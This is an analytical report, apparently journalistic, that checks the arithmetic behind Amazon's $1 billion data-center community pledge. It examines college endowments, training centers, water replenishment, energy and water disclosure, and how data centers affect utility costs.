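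The national target is harder to believe. The EDU Ledger's *Amazon’s Free-College Pledge Comes Amid Data Center Backlash* (2026) describes a plan to connect more than 300,000 residents with no-cost degrees and credentials, but the funding is consistent only with Amazon's narrower estimate that this many could gain access.

An endowment is an invested fund that pays out a small part of its value each year so that the rest can last. At a typical rate of 4 to 5%, a $100 million endowment pays out $4 million to $5 million a year, or $20 million to $25 million over the five years of Built Together.

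| Money available for students | Total over five years | Average for each of 300,000 students |
|---|---|---|
| Payout from a $100 million endowment | $20–25 million | $67–83 |
| The whole $100 million, spent down | $100 million | About $333 |
| All of Built Together, with nothing left for its other parts | $1 billion | About $3,333 |

If the typical student needs $1,500 to finish a credential after all other aid, the endowment payout would cover about 13,000 to 17,000 students in five years, or around one in twenty of Amazon's 300,000. The actual amount needed will vary by state and course. At $1,500 each, covering all 300,000 would take $450 million. Amazon could take that from the unassigned $800 million, which would leave $350 million for everything else.

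Endowments help the colleges because they last beyond Amazon's five-year program, and a company can't easily take one back if it loses interest in a region. After 20 years of 5% annual payouts, students will have received as much as Amazon gave, and the fund should still be there. But Amazon can count the full $100 million toward its billion as soon as it makes the gift, while students will receive at most a quarter of that amount during the program's five years.

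Reporters can test this in Virginia, where Amazon says it is giving "tens of millions of dollars" to the Virginia Foundation for Community College Education. They can ask the foundation for the exact amount and whether it can spend the gift itself or only the returns. If the gift is $50 million, it would provide $10 million a year if spent over five years, or $2 million to $2.5 million a year as an endowment. Roger Wehner, an AWS vice president, said the support would let "tens of thousands of Virginians" earn a degree or credential, which is much more believable if the foundation can spend the gift itself.

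### Training centers

Amazon has three skilled trades centers open and six in development, and it plans 16 more. To train 100,000 workers a year, the 25 centers would need to average 4,000 each.

Whether they can do this depends on how long the courses are. Amazon already runs two-day workshops in fiber optic splicing, or welding glass cables together, according to its plans for Pennsylvania. Amazon says it also has a paid four-week course that introduces people to electrical systems, fiber and data center operations. A center that ran 125 two-day workshops a year would need 32 people in each to reach 4,000. If it offered only the four-week course, it would need about 300 trainees at a time, all year round.

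An electrician's apprenticeship takes years, so most of the 100,000 trainees would almost certainly take short courses. Short courses are fine if they lead to jobs, but in a headcount, two days of splicing count the same as a long apprenticeship. Amazon should therefore also publish the hours of training and the number of people hired.

The stated funding is also modest. If the whole $100 million goes to the 16 new centers, each gets about $6.25 million. That may be enough to equip a center but probably not to run a large one for years, so Amazon or its contractors would have to pay the running costs from another budget.

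Amazon can't build data centers without electricians and fiber technicians, so it would probably have paid for some of this training even without any public backlash. Workers still benefit from the skills and wages, but a county should not treat a training center as compensation for hosting a data center. Construction crews travel, so a local trainee may spend the next two years building a campus three counties away.

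### Efficiency upgrades and water projects

An "efficiency upgrade" can be anything from sealing a drafty window to replacing a heating system, so the cost of upgrading Amazon's target of 30,000 homes and 300 schools and community buildings could vary widely. For illustration, the total would be $120 million at $3,000 per home and $100,000 per larger building. At $15,000 and $1 million, it would be $750 million, nearly all the money Amazon has not itemized. Without a budget, it is hard to judge the target.

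Residents should find out what work Amazon will pay for, who selects the homes, and whether renters can apply without their landlord. Amazon could sensibly use organizations that already do this work. In Indiana, it is putting $2.5 million into energy assistance and efficiency programs for low-income customers of Indiana Michigan Power, through the Indiana Community Action Association. Even if the association spent all of that money on $3,000 upgrades, it would reach only about 830 homes.

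Amazon's recent water projects give some idea of scale. Amazon says it is investing about $3.75 million in a project in Somervell County, Texas, that it expects to return more than 330 million gallons a year to the Brazos River Basin. That is about $11 for every 1,000 gallons returned each year. In northeastern Missouri, Amazon is working with Arable Labs to help farmers irrigate more efficiently. The project is expected to save 100 million gallons a year within the local watershed, according to Pulse 2.0's *Amazon To Invest Several Billion Dollars In Missouri Data Center Campus*.

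A project in the Brazos basin may not be "local" to the county, because the basin stretches across much of Texas and water saved far downstream does little for a well near Glen Rose. A county should ask where the project is, and should also ask for measured results, since both figures are forecasts. Amazon also needs projects like these to reach its water positive goal, so it would have had a reason to fund them without Built Together.

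### Local money and who controls it

The community fund is the most flexible part of the program and can pay for roads, parks, fire equipment, affordable housing and food assistance. Garman promised to work with county officials and "trusted community organizations" to choose the best investments. "This is not Amazon deciding what communities need," he wrote, in a passage Osmonbekov quotes.

Whether communities decide how the money is spent depends on who picks the organizations and who has the final say. If Amazon decides which groups to trust and approves every grant, residents are only advising the company. If communities do decide, they should be able to fund scrutiny of data centers. A county can test Garman's promise by proposing something Amazon would not have chosen, such as an independent noise study or a lawyer to review the county's agreement with the company.

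The fund also creates a conflict of interest, because county officials who help steer Amazon's money may later vote on Amazon's next rezoning request. A supervisor who has just announced a new playground will find it awkward to turn down the company that paid for it, even with nothing to gain personally. Giving the officials' role to a committee whose members have no say in land-use decisions would reduce that pressure. So would a fixed payment schedule that does not change when a permit comes up for a vote.

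Amazon's existing local funds are small. Amazon plans to invest $10 billion in Richmond County, North Carolina, where it started a fund with $150,000 and capped each grant at $10,000. The $150,000 equals $1.50 for every $100,000 of the planned investment. Its fund for northeastern Pennsylvania was $250,000.

Funds of this size suit food pantries and robotics clubs, but not roads or affordable housing. A new fire engine can cost several times as much as the Richmond County fund. To spend $200 million a year through funds of $150,000, Amazon would need more than 1,300 of them. So either Built Together will make much larger local grants than Amazon has made before, or most of the money will go elsewhere.

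### The first grants

Amazon has announced several gifts and projects since October, but it has not connected all of them to Built Together.

| Place | What Amazon announced | Does Amazon call it Built Together? | New or existing effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | "Tens of millions" for community college costs | Yes | New money in a long-running partnership |
| Montgomery County, Missouri | $150,000 for 16 organizations | No | Amazon had announced the fund by June 2026 |
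| Somervell County, Texas | Support for education and job training; a community fund to follow | Yes, for the education and training | New site |
| Louisa County, Virginia | Rooftop solar for a charity that runs a food pantry | No | A separate grant |
| Fayette County, Ohio | Two technology classrooms, at a school and a YMCA | No | Part of a program with 26 such rooms in Ohio |

The Virginia gift is by far the largest, and the best evidence that Built Together has started. Virginia is also where Amazon most needs local support, with officials in Loudoun County objecting to one of its projects. That need doesn't make the gift less useful to students at Northern Virginia Community College, but it suggests that other states may not get the same terms.

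In Montgomery County, Amazon gave grants to 16 groups, averaging about $9,400 each. The largest, $12,000, went to the Hermann Community Food Pantry. Other recipients plan a diaper program, a food forest and repairs to a ballpark. A small nonprofit can do a lot with $9,400, and an outsider can check the results by calling every group in an afternoon.

Amazon expects the solar panels from its Louisa County grant to save the Louisa County Resource Council about $1,000 a month, and the council estimates that this could provide nearly 48,000 meals a year. Savings of $12,000 a year would come to 25 cents a meal, which is possible only if the council gets much of its food free or very cheaply. The dollar savings are the better measure because anyone can confirm them from the electricity bills. Amazon should report its other outcomes in units that are equally easy to check.

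### Critics and the size of the fund

Critics have focused on how little Amazon is giving relative to what it spends. Ars Technica reported in October 2026 that the environmental group Stand.earth called the program "a drop in the bucket". *Amazon promises to spend $1 billion on communities* (Morales, 2026) put the program at 0.1% of Amazon's AI infrastructure investment for the year and reported that some critics consider it a "bribe".

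The percentage is about right, since $200 million a year is 0.09% of the $220 billion Amazon forecasts for one year of investment. Using the full $1 billion would give 0.45%, but that figure covers five years of gifts.

Amazon could afford much more than this share. Doubling the program would cost it another nine cents for every $100 of capital spending, so a county can ask for a larger contribution without threatening the company's ability to build. The share is also too small to be a sacrifice for Amazon.

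But a share of capital spending can't show whether the program is big enough, because part of the $220 billion will go to assets far from any host county. The share is also an odd standard of fairness. If Amazon halved its construction budget and left Built Together unchanged, the share would double, but no more students would get help. A better standard is how much a project harms its neighbors, through noise, traffic or strain on public services, and whether the people harmed receive anything. By that standard, even a program ten times the size of Built Together could fail a county if none of the money reached the people living nearest the site.

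The charge of bribery overstates what Amazon has announced. A bribe is a payment to an official for a decision, while these are public gifts to colleges and charities, some in places where Amazon has operated for years. The charge would be more persuasive if Amazon made a grant conditional on a favorable vote or delayed one until a permit came through. Residents can look for this by comparing the dates of grants and permit decisions. Even so, Amazon clearly hopes to change minds. *Free Community College Part of Amazon’s $1B Data Center Plan* (Palmer, 2026) presented the college money to a higher education audience as part of a plan to quell the backlash.

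When Microsoft published its own promises to communities in January, Stand.earth (2026) said they read like a sales pitch asking residents to "just trust us". The objection applies equally to the $800 million that Amazon has not itemized. Amazon could answer it fairly easily by publishing a budget for each part of the program and signing grant agreements with recipients.

### Meta's $550 million

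Meta reported in March that it had put more than $550 million into water and sewer systems in the places that host its data centers, according to Osmonbekov. That is more than half of Amazon's total for all purposes, so Amazon looks stingy at first glance.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because Meta's is money it says it has already spent, over a period that may be longer or shorter than five years, while Amazon's is money it has promised to spend. Water and sewer works are also expensive, and a data center may need them to operate. If Meta pays for a larger water main that serves both its own site and 2,000 houses, the town gains, but Meta would have had to pay for some of that pipe anyway. Amazon's training centers raise the same problem.

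Pipes have one clear advantage over a program of small grants, which is that the town still has them if the company leaves. A county negotiating with Amazon could reasonably point to Meta's spending and ask for water infrastructure too. It should first ask its own engineer what the water system needs and how much of the work is needed only for the data center.

### Whether the money is new

Amazon says it spent more than $1 billion over the previous three years in communities with a large data center presence, ABC News reported. That averages more than $333 million a year, compared with $200 million a year in the new program, Built Together. If Built Together replaced the older spending, the annual total would fall by more than 40%.

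The $1 billion that Built Together would provide over five years comes on top of Amazon's existing efforts, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is spending $1 billion to win over towns* (2026). If so, Amazon's total community spending should rise to about $533 million a year, or roughly $2.7 billion over the five years.

| Average yearly total during the program | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| $533 million or more | The money is additional, if Amazon counts the same things as before |
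| About $433 million | Half of it is additional |
| About $333 million | Amazon has given existing spending a new name |
| About $200 million | Built Together has replaced the older programs |

This test should use an average over several years, because one large payment can distort a single year's total. A $100 million endowment would raise the total in the year Amazon paid it, even if nothing else changed.

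The past average could also hide a rising trend. Suppose Amazon spent $200 million in the first of the three years, $300 million in the second and $500 million in the third. The three-year total would still be $1 billion, but future spending of $533 million a year would be only $33 million above the latest year. Amazon should publish the total for each of the three years, not just their sum. It should also publish the number of host communities, since total spending could rise while each community received less.

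Changes in what Amazon counts could also undermine the comparison. The past $1 billion might include staff time or road improvements that a project required. AWS also has a $2.5 billion education and training program called Future Ready 2030. If Amazon counted the Virginia gift under both programs, each would look larger with no additional money going to students. Tax payments should not count toward the total, because Amazon owes them whether or not it has a community program.

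The local funds offer a small early test of whether Amazon has raised its spending. The fund in Montgomery County predates Built Together, so Amazon can't fairly count its $150,000 as new money. Somervell County's fund will come later. If it is also about $150,000, with similar limits on each grant, Built Together will have changed little for local groups there. A fund of several million dollars would be good evidence of an increase.

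### Checking the outcomes

Garman promised annual funding for local priorities, with "transparent reporting on outcomes". The promise is welcome, but keeping it would mean reporting what the payments achieved, such as credentials or jobs from the college program and lower energy use the winter after a home upgrade.

The most useful report would be a spreadsheet with one row for each grant and columns for the county, recipient, amount promised, amount paid, date, result, and whether the grant belonged to Built Together or an older program. A reporter could then calculate the annual totals and see which counties had received nothing.

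Residents can get this information without waiting for Amazon to publish it. Public colleges and school districts have to answer records requests, and many US charities file annual tax returns that anyone can read. A resident can ask the college how many students Amazon's money has paid for and what the average payment was. The school district should be able to produce its energy bills from before and after an upgrade. A local group that was awarded a grant can say whether the money arrived and whether Amazon attached any conditions, including limits on what the group may say about the company.

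## Annual reporting of energy and water use

Residents can ask a college or a food pantry what happened to a grant, but they depend on Amazon and its utilities for a data center's meter readings. Amazon's promise to publish its energy and water use every year could therefore be very useful, depending on the level of detail. Amazon already publishes a worldwide total for water, but a county can learn almost nothing about its own wells from that.

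### What Amazon will publish, and when

Amazon has promised to report each year on its energy use and efficiency, its water use and efficiency, and the share of its energy that is carbon-free. Inside the Suits' *Amazon's data centre commitment* (2026), a web page that tracks each promise, lists October 2027 as the deadline for the first figures, but that date is the site's interpretation of the promise to report annually. Amazon may well publish them earlier, since it released its main figures for 2025 in June and July 2026.

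Neither that page nor Capelouto mentions figures for individual states or sites, so readers should expect worldwide totals until Amazon says otherwise. There is some reason to hope for more detail, because Amazon's chief sustainability officer, Kara Hurst, said ten days before Garman's post that the company would seek to be more transparent about the environmental impact of its data centers (Angelo, 2026, *‘Hold us accountable’ on data centers, Amazon sustainability chief says*).

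Amazon had made parts of this promise before. An early version of its *Water Positive Methodology* committed the company to updating its worldwide water usage effectiveness (WUE) every year from 2023. In July 2026, Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025 AWS Summary* included a plan to report the carbon-free share "in the future". The summary doesn't give the total electricity used by Amazon's data centers, so this total would be the most valuable addition.

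| Figure | Already public for 2025 | What annual reports could add |
|---|---|---|
| Data center electricity | No total in the AWS summary | A total, ideally for each site |
| PUE | 1.14 worldwide; 1.15 in Northern Virginia | More places |
| Water withdrawn | 9.4 billion liters worldwide; 996 million in Virginia | More places, sources and months |
| WUE | 0.12 worldwide; 0.06 in Northern Virginia | More places |
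| Carbon-free share | A claim to match all electricity with renewable energy | A percentage, with the method behind it |

Reporters can already estimate the missing electricity total. Dividing 9.4 billion liters of water by the WUE of 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour gives about 78 billion kilowatt-hours for the computers. Multiplying that by the PUE of 1.14 gives about 89 billion for the entire data centers, or an average draw of roughly 10 gigawatts. Rounding in the WUE alone means the total could be anywhere from 86 to 93 billion, and the two water figures may not cover exactly the same buildings. If Amazon later publishes a 2025 total far outside that range, reporters should ask which sites it counted.

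### Who checks the figures

Amazon says a "trusted third-party provider" assured its 2025 data on water withdrawal and replenishment, but it did not name the firm. The company also has much more detailed data than it publishes. According to Amazon's *AWS Customer Water Withdrawals Methodology* (2026), it collects withdrawal data for each site, mainly from utility bills and outside operators' reports, and an independent auditor verifies the site figures every year. Amazon therefore has the data to report more than a worldwide total.

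AWS uses this data to estimate each customer's share of the water withdrawn in each AWS region, such as Ohio or Frankfurt. Customers get the estimates by July of the following year, and the data goes back to 2023. TechInformed pointed out that customers don't get the water's source, the amount consumed or any figures for individual facilities. People who live near the data centers can't look up the total withdrawn in their region.

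An auditor, Apex, reviewed part of this system. Its *Independent Assurance Statement* covers the method AWS uses to divide water use among customers but excludes the total being divided, so it is not an audit of Amazon's water use. The statement gives "limited" assurance, meaning that Apex found no sign of a material error, which is weaker than confirming that the results are right.

Each year, Amazon can choose either an outside firm or its own internal auditors to audit its progress toward its water positive goal. An internal audit can catch mistakes, but it won't persuade a skeptical county board. The annual report should name an outside auditor and include a statement covering the totals.

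### What PUE leaves out

At AWS's PUE of 1.14, a site whose computers draw 100 megawatts needs another 14 for overhead. At 1.25, which Amazon gives as the average for the public cloud industry, it would need 25. The lower PUE therefore saves the grid 11 megawatts, although it is slightly worse than the latest figures from Microsoft and Google, according to the sustainability news site Trellis.

If the same site doubles its computing load to 200 megawatts and improves its PUE to 1.10, its overhead still rises to 20 megawatts, and its total demand rises from 114 to 220 megawatts. PUE also doesn't measure how much useful work the computers do, so a building full of old, inefficient chips can have an excellent PUE.

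An operator can also improve its water figures by using more electricity. Chillers that work like large air conditioners can replace evaporative cooling, but Amazon says they typically need 25 to 35% more electricity, often when other customers are also using more power to keep cool. This is a good argument for using some water on hot days, and for publishing both ratios for each site, because a worldwide average does not show which towns gave up water to save electricity.

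### The carbon-free share

Amazon says it matched 100% of its 2025 electricity use with renewable sources. It calculates this figure by adding the output of the renewable projects it has supported to the renewable power already on the grids where it operates, then dividing the sum by its worldwide electricity use. Solar power generated in Spain can therefore offset gas-fired power used at night in Virginia.

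The result depends heavily on timing as well as location. Suppose a data center uses 100 megawatt-hours during the day and 100 at night, and a solar farm produces 200 during the day. Amazon could call the site 100% carbon-free by comparing the totals over 24 hours. The figure would be 50% if Amazon compared use and solar output hour by hour, because the night's electricity came from something else. Amazon should say which method it uses before anyone quotes the new percentage.

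Totals matter here too, because Amazon's carbon target covers only emissions per unit of electricity. Hurst (2026) announced the target, which is measured against 2019, in *Amazon sets goal to cut electricity carbon intensity 65% by 2030*. If Amazon used more than about 2.9 times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2019, it could meet the target and still emit more carbon in total. Its overall carbon footprint rose 16% in 2025, according to Hale (2026), in *Amazon reveals it used more energy than New Zealand in 2025*, even though Amazon says it matched all its electricity with renewables that year. Buying clean power doesn't eliminate emissions from construction and the rest of the supply chain.

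### Measuring water

Amazon reports the water it withdraws, which is more than the water it consumes. The difference is mainly water that many cooling systems have to drain and replace because minerals build up as water evaporates. If an operator lets the minerals reach three times their original concentration, two of every three liters it takes in evaporate and the third is drained.

A town needs figures for both withdrawal and consumption. Withdrawal is the water the utility has to supply, and consumption is the part that will not return to the sewage plant or the river. TechInformed notes that the reporting standard GRI 303 requires a company to disclose withdrawal, discharge and consumption separately, with further totals by source and for areas under water stress.

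Neither number includes the water that power plants use to make a data center's electricity. If those plants evaporated one liter per kilowatt-hour, for example, supplying a site that uses 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year would evaporate 1 billion liters, almost ten times the 105 million liters the site itself would withdraw at Amazon's average rate. The actual amount per kilowatt-hour varies widely, since wind turbines need almost no water and many coal and nuclear plants need a lot. Meta is the only company that reports this indirect consumption, according to a Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam study cited by the energy news site Latitude Media.

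Annual averages also don't show water use on the hottest days, which worry water managers most. Amazon evaporates water less than 10% of the year, generally when the outside air is hotter than about 85°F. A building that averages 13,000 gallons a day uses about 4.7 million gallons a year. If it used all of that during the hottest 10% of hours, it would need about 5,400 gallons an hour. Ten such buildings would use about 325,000 gallons in six hot hours, compared with a daily average of 130,000. The town needs pumps and pipes large enough for that peak, or the campus has to store water in advance.

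### Garman's water claims

The arithmetic behind Garman's figures mostly holds up, but the figures are national and most of the disputes are local. Garman wrote that data centers' direct consumption is about 0.5% of all direct industrial water use in the United States. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, estimated that US data centers directly consumed 17 billion gallons in 2023, Latitude Media reported. If that is 0.5%, American industry directly uses about 3.4 trillion gallons a year. The laboratory projected that data centers could consume nearly 33 billion gallons by 2028, which would be about 1% of the same total.

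Amazon has not stated this claim consistently. In June it said data centers used less than 0.5% of industrial water worldwide, but in October Garman gave about the same percentage for the United States alone. Both could be true, but Amazon should publish the data center total and the overall total behind each percentage. Garman also divided data centers' water consumption by "use", which can mean withdrawal, a larger measure. If it does here, the percentage understates data centers' share.

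Garman's "~200x" comparison with golf is fair if the figure for golf is right. The Executive Brief's *Amazon says AI data centers used 2.5B gallons in 2025* puts water use at US golf courses at 531 billion gallons a year, about 212 times Amazon's worldwide withdrawal of 2.5 billion gallons. It is a news digest and not a strong source. If the country has about 16,000 courses, each uses an average of around 91,000 gallons a day, as much as seven average Amazon data centers. A large campus can therefore use more water than the local golf course.

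Garman also wrote that an average Amazon data center uses less than 13,000 gallons of water a day, compared with about 170,000 for a typical data center. The Amazon figure is plausible and implies an average over at least 520 or so buildings. The company gave no source for the 170,000 figure. By these numbers, a typical data center uses about 13 times as much water as an Amazon one, although the company claims to be only seven times as efficient.

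A building's water use depends on its size as well as its efficiency. Combining the daily figures with Amazon's efficiency figures shows how large each building would have to be.

| | Average Amazon data center | Garman's typical data center |
|---|---|---|
| Water per day | 13,000 gallons | 170,000 gallons |
| Water per kilowatt-hour | 0.12 liters | 0.84 liters |
| Implied average computing load | 17 megawatts | 32 megawatts |

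Both claims can be true only if the typical data center has nearly twice the computing load of Amazon's average building. That seems unlikely, because Amazon is one of the largest operators in the world, unless its average includes many small spaces that it leases or shares. The 170,000 figure could also come from a group of unusually large or water-intensive buildings. Either way, county officials should ignore the factor of 13 and ask about the specific building they are considering. A building with a computing load of 100 megawatts would use about 76,000 gallons a day at Amazon's average efficiency, nearly six times Garman's figure.

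The sevenfold claim is better supported, but it depends on a conversion. In a footnote to its *Water stewardship* page, Amazon explains that it started from an estimate that the industry consumes 0.56 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. It then assumed that cooling systems drain a third of the water they withdraw, which converts 0.56 liters consumed into 0.84 withdrawn. This is a reasonable way to make the figures comparable. But if nearly all of the water Amazon withdraws evaporates, the industry consumes closer to 4.7 times as much per kilowatt-hour as Amazon does.

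The 0.56 estimate comes from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam study. Its researcher had to use International Energy Agency data on the whole industry, and wrote that operators "urgently" need to disclose more detail so that others can improve the estimate. So Amazon is comparing itself with an average that is uncertain partly because companies like Amazon have published so little data.

Amazon compares less favorably with named rivals, but still well. The Seattle television station KIRO 7 gives recent WUE figures of 0.19 for Meta, 0.27 for Microsoft and 1.15 for Google. Amazon's 0.12 is better than all three, but Meta uses only about 1.6 times as much water per kilowatt-hour. The Google figure is uncertain because Trellis' *Behind Amazon’s industry-leading water efficiency score* reports that Google has not published a WUE. Google's total of 9.9 billion gallons also covers its offices and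 other operations, while Amazon's covers only AWS, so the totals don't show how the data centers compare.

Garman was right to reject the claim that a typical data center uses five million gallons of water a day. That is more than two-thirds of what all of Amazon's data centers together withdrew on an average day in 2025. But a particular site could still be harmful even if the average is much lower. Brandon Oyer, who runs AWS's energy and water work in the Americas, told Latitude Media that total water volumes are "just big numbers" and that efficiency is the best metric. A town with a limited supply still has to plan for the total volume.

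### The Virginia fact sheet

AWS's *Virginia Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) is the best example of more detailed reporting. It reports that AWS withdrew 263,169,407 gallons of water in 2025, or about 721,000 gallons a day. About 55 average Amazon data centers would use that much, at 13,000 gallons a day each.

The actual number of buildings is probably higher, because AWS uses less water per kilowatt-hour in Virginia, where its WUE was 0.06, half the worldwide average. If the buildings were the same size as Amazon's average, each would use about 6,500 gallons a day, and the total would cover about 111 buildings. The same figures imply that AWS used around 19 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in the region. AWS could replace these estimates with actual figures by adding two lines to the sheet.

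AWS gives the total for "Virginia" in the version quoted above, but it gave the same number of liters for "Northern Virginia" in an earlier version. It did not explain the change. Most likely, the total covers the AWS region called US East (Northern Virginia), and someone later replaced the region's name with the state's. Both labels would be right if all of AWS's Virginia data centers in 2025 were in the north of the state. The difference will matter more as new campuses open farther south, so AWS should list the counties the total covers.

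Some of the water is reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater. In Loudoun County, 19 of AWS's 22 operational sites use it. AWS is also paying for a treatment plant upgrade and a pipeline in Stafford County, and expects its sites there to run on reclaimed water once they are fully operational. Using reclaimed water is one of the strongest parts of Amazon's record because it directly reduces demand on the drinking water supply. But the company counts reclaimed water in its withdrawals, and the sheet does not break down the 263 million gallons by source.

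A worldwide total can also hide local changes, as the Virginia figures show. Amazon says it cut water use in Northern Virginia by 42% from 2024 to 2025, which implies a drop of about 190 million gallons. Withdrawals at all the sites it owns and operates fell by only 2%, or at most about 50 million gallons. If the Virginia sites are in that group, Amazon's other sites must have withdrawn roughly 140 million gallons more than the year before. The worldwide figure doesn't show where that increase happened, which residents near those sites would want to know.

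AWS already has a sheet for Georgia and a similar one for California (AWS, 2026). Extending the format to every state where it operates would be an easy first step. State totals can still hide how much energy and water a large campus uses in a small town, so figures for each site would be better.

### Returning more water than it uses

By the end of 2025, Amazon was 75% of the way to becoming water positive, up from 53% a year earlier. Amazon's *Water Positive Methodology* (2026) gives the formula:

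**Water positive % = (reused water + replenished water) ÷ (total withdrawal − water from sustainable sources) × 100**

"Reused water" is cooling water that a data center passes on to someone else, such as a farmer. "Replenished water" comes from projects Amazon funds, and "sustainable sources" are recycled water and rain collected on site. Amazon subtracts the sustainable sources before calculating the percentage, so the percentage is higher than the share of all its water that it returns.

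The subtraction is fairly small for 2025. AWS withdrew 9.4 billion liters and saved about 849 million liters of drinking water by using reclaimed water, which leaves about 8.6 billion. A score of 75% would require a credit of about 6.4 billion liters, or 68% of total withdrawals. This may be why Latitude Media reported that Amazon returned two-thirds of its water, while Amazon said it returned three gallons for every four it used.

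In its AWS summary, Amazon also reports that replenishment projects returned 9.4 billion liters in 2025, the same amount its data centers withdrew. By the formula above, that would put the company at about 110%, which does not match the percentage it reports. The replenishment total may include projects for Amazon's warehouses in India, which have a separate goal, or it may be the yearly rate that projects had reached by December. Amazon should explain the discrepancy of 3 billion liters, because it is asking people to trust this percentage until 2030.

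Where Amazon returns water matters more to residents than the formula it uses. The CEO Water Mandate (2021), a UN-backed initiative on corporate water use, defines replenishment as returning water to the local catchment it came from. Amazon's rules are looser. It aims to be water positive worldwide and also within each water-scarce basin where AWS withdraws more than 25 million gallons a year, about as much as five average data centers use. It has no separate target for basins it doesn't class as scarce, or for scarce basins where AWS stays below that threshold.

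About 22% of the water that AWS's owned and leased data centers withdrew in 2025 came from areas of high or extremely high water stress, and 48% came from areas of low stress, so the local test probably applies to only a minority of Amazon's water. Elsewhere, Amazon gives priority to projects close to where it takes water, but it can choose one in a wider river basin if nothing closer is reasonably available. Residents can look for nearby projects in Amazon's *Water Replenishment Project Portfolio* (2025), which lists the 35 it had announced by August 2025.

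The type of replenishment project also matters. In Virginia, Amazon plans to replenish more than 630 million gallons of water a year, well over twice what it withdrew there in 2025.

| Virginia project | Gallons a year | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Dairy farms | 500 million | Reduces nutrient runoff into waterways |
| Watershed restoration | 88 million | Restores local watersheds |
| Affordable housing | 45 million | Finds and fixes leaks |

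The dairy project accounts for nearly 80% of the total, but it makes water cleaner without adding to the supply. Amazon's method counts the volume of water that becomes less polluted. Cleaner rivers are worth paying for, especially around the Chesapeake Bay, but they don't give a utility more water to meet a data center's demand. The leak repairs do save water that homes would otherwise waste, and would offset about 17% of AWS's 2025 withdrawals in the state.

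Timing creates a similar problem. The conservation group WWF has asked whether water balance goals reduce a company's effects "where and when those impacts manifest." A gallon returned in a wet February does not help a town in August, when data centers evaporate most of their water. In Hermiston, Oregon, Amazon is funding a system that deals with this well by taking water from the Columbia River during high winter flows and storing it underground for drier months.

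Some replenishment figures are also estimates. Amazon meters the flow where it can, but for many projects it models the benefit using data on rainfall, soil and slope. It commits to updating many of those models with actual rainfall each year, and to funding projects that would not happen without Amazon. A good annual report would label each volume as measured or modeled, so that readers don't treat the two as equally certain.

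### What rivals and regulators require

Google and Meta already report water withdrawals for every municipality where they operate, according to Latitude Media, though only after a data center has opened. Google, Meta and Microsoft have also published company-wide totals since at least 2020, while Amazon published its first in June 2026. If Amazon's annual reports contain only worldwide figures, it will be publishing in 2027 the kind of totals its rivals were already publishing in 2020.

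European law goes further in some respects. Under Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power must report each site's energy use, water use, renewable energy and reused heat, among other things, to an EU database every year. Amazon runs data centers in the EU, so it already has to prepare these figures for those sites. But the public sees mostly national and EU-wide totals, because the regulation keeps the figures for individual data centers confidential.

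American states have been slower to require reporting. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required data center operators to report their expected and actual water use to their water suppliers. Without such a law, a resident's best source is often the local water utility. Residents may be able to get a public utility's meter readings through a records request, and those readings can show monthly peaks that a company's annual total leaves out. A county can also require the data as a condition of approving a project.

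### What a useful report would contain

Amazon already collects most of the following figures or could calculate them from its bills. It should publish them in a spreadsheet, with one row for each site:

- Electricity used during the year, in kilowatt-hours, and the highest demand, in megawatts.
- Water withdrawn each month, and on the single day of highest use.
- Water consumed and water discharged, as separate figures.
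- The source of the water: drinking water supply, wells, rivers, rain or reclaimed wastewater.
- PUE and WUE, with the totals used to calculate them.
- Whether Amazon owns, leases or shares the building, including sites where another company runs the cooling.
- The carbon-free share of electricity on the local grid, hour by hour, alongside any worldwide percentage.
- An estimate of the water that power plants used to supply the site.
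- Each replenishment project in the same watershed, with the volume delivered that year and whether Amazon measured or modeled it.
- The same figures for earlier years, starting with 2023, and an explanation of any correction or change of label.
- The name of the outside auditor, with a signed statement covering the totals.

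## The promise not to raise electricity bills, and the power behind it

Annual energy totals will show how much electricity Amazon's data centers use, but not how that demand affects other customers' bills. Amazon says its data centers do not raise their neighbors' bills because it pays for the power they use and any grid work they need. But even if Amazon pays everything its utility charges, it can still make power more expensive for other people, because a very large customer can raise the market price that everyone pays.

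Amazon's Commitment, as quoted by Inside the Suits, describes what the company pays for power as "sufficient to cover both the energy and infrastructure improvements" its sites might need. That describes Amazon's own bill, but the effect on other customers' bills depends on how the local utility divides its fixed costs and how prices change in the regional power market.

### How a utility shares its fixed costs

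Part of every electric bill pays for poles, wires and other equipment that costs about the same no matter how much power people use. Amazon compares this equipment to a highway on-ramp that a new factory needs, where someone has to decide whether the factory or the town pays.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so it has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. Then a data center operator asks for another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

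| What happens | Fixed costs per year | Kilowatt-hours sold | Charge per kilowatt-hour | Effect on a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $1,000 million | 10 billion | 10.0 cents | None |
| New plant adds $150 million | $1,150 million | 12 billion | 9.6 cents | About $4 less |
| New plant adds $400 million | $1,400 million | 12 billion | 11.7 cents | About $17 more |
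| New plant adds $150 million, but the data center never opens | $1,150 million | 10 billion | 11.5 cents | $15 more |

At the old rate of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the data center would pay $200 million, so that is the break-even point. If serving it costs $400 million, its neighbors are protected only if it pays the full $400 million, or 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center that pays the same rate as everyone else may therefore not cover the cost of serving it.

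Utilities use minimum payments to guard against the last case, in which the data center never opens. Amazon's 80% guarantee to Indiana Michigan Power is an example, but Amazon did not volunteer it. Inside the Suits found that the utility's standard tariff requires the same minimum of any customer that needs at least 70 megawatts at one site, or 150 across several. A site that contracts for 500 megawatts and uses 200 still has to pay for 400. These customers must also sign up for at least 12 years and pay a fee if they later give up more than a fifth of their capacity. The minimum doesn't show that the rate itself is high enough, though.

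### How a data center raises market prices

In much of the country, utilities buy power through regional markets. The grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough power, then pays every accepted plant the price of the most expensive offer it took. Some regions also have a capacity market, an auction in which the operator pays power plants to be available in the future. Customers pay for both the power and the capacity.

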